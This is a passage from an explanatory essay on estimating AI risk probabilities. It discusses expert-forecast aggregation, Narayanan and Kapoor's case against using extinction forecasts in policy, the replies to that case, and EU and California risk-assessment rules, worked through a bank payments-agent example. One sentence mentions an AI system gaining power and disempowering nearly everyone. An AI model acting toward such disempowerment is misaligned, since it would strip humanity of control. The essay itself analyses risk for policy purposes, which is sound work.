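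Most of the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent therefore comes from the choice of average. About half of the random combinations of these 42 people's opinions give a low number, but that doesn't show that there is an even chance of living in a low-risk world.

Bates's broader point still holds despite these objections. The insurer's 20.5 percent estimate doesn't show that the AI model is either fairly safe or very dangerous, and this affects what the bank should do. If a $50 million safeguard would prevent a $1 billion failure, it saves $205 million on average, so the bank should buy it. But if the AI model is sound, the safeguard saves only $10 million and the bank has wasted $40 million. A test that shows which kind of model the bank has would be worth up to $20 million, because there is an even chance that it would avoid this waste. The test would be worth nothing if every agent were known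 to have a 20.5 percent chance of failure, although the insurer's estimate would be the same.

Bates similarly recommends spending more to find out whether the risk from AGI is high or low. In the survey, one of the most informative questions was whether an AI system that had gained some power could go on to disempower nearly everyone.

### The case against using extinction forecasts in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't use forecasts of human extinction from AI. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction from AI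 have none of these.

Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often a much larger one will happen and what it would do. Forecasters of AI failures have no comparable record or theory, so they rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12 percent or less.

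Track records reveal little about whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny probabilities, because ordinary scoring rules hardly penalise it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a number below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

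These numbers are so large partly because only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1 percent, and partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with probabilities below 1 percent, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to detect this kind of exaggeration with the logarithmic score. But nobody has a thousand independent questions about rare AI disasters with known answers, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't tell from existing records whom to trust.

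They suspect the forecasts are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They would still use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check. Their argument is weaker for the payments agent than for extinction, because banks can count thefts and can plant errors as tests.

### Replies to the argument

Refusing to estimate the probability of a failure doesn't remove it from the decision. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent a $1 billion failure, it pays for itself when the failure has more than a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Someone who rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower. A government might have other reasons to reject it, such as who would have to pay.

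A rough range is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose the banks could pay $10 million a year for an emergency stop that halves the cost of any failure. If a failure costs $1 billion, the stop pays for itself at more than 0.02 failures a year. Both columns of the payments report show a higher rate, so the banks can buy it without first working out how the checks are linked. Making the checks independent for $30 million a year is a harder decision, because it would save $97 million a year if the second column is right and nothing if the first is. The banks should plant errors and measure the shared fraction before they pay for it.

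Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. The reader added that Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if forecasts are as unreliable as they believe.

Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) because they complement scenario planning and let people see who predicts AI progress accurately. Probabilities can show this for questions that get an answer, but Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that good calibration describes a forecaster's predictions as a whole and doesn't guarantee that any single one is reliable.

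Others argue that precision doesn't matter when so much is at stake. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent research and precautions even if there is only a 1 percent chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity might not survive. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) quotes a stronger version, in which 1 percent confidence in one model that predicts extreme stakes outweighs 99 percent confidence in models that don't.

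This argument works only if the 1 percent is justified, and many people seem to use 1 percent to mean "very unlikely". If the true figure is one in a million, the expected harm is 10,000 times smaller. Someone could also give 1 percent to a model in which restricting AI causes the catastrophe, for instance by preventing a cure for a pandemic. The argument is therefore more persuasive for research, which is fairly cheap and could improve the estimate, than for stopping AI development.

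### What the EU and California require

Some developers now have to assess these risks even if they don't trust the estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe two sets of requirements. One is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies that sign it to estimate and model "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced AI models. The companies must use "state of the art" methods, but the Code doesn't define the term, and experts disagree about which methods qualify.

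California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires them to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and the precautions they take. A risk is catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The 2026 expert panel's question used a financial threshold of $100 billion, so a much smaller payments failure could count under SB 53.

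Jackson and colleagues say that both leave most of the method open. If so, one developer could report 0.040 failures a year for a payments agent, another could report 0.137 for the same agent, and both developers might comply. A regulator could make such reports comparable by requiring a list of the scenarios covered and a second result that allows for shared causes.

The workshop's participants thought that outside evaluators should be able to challenge a developer's risk model, and that no organisation should audit a company it also sells services to. They suggested giving some readers more information than others, because publishing every detail could help attackers. The banks' customers could learn which scenarios the estimate covers and which checks might fail together, while only a regulator would see exactly how a thief could bypass those checks.
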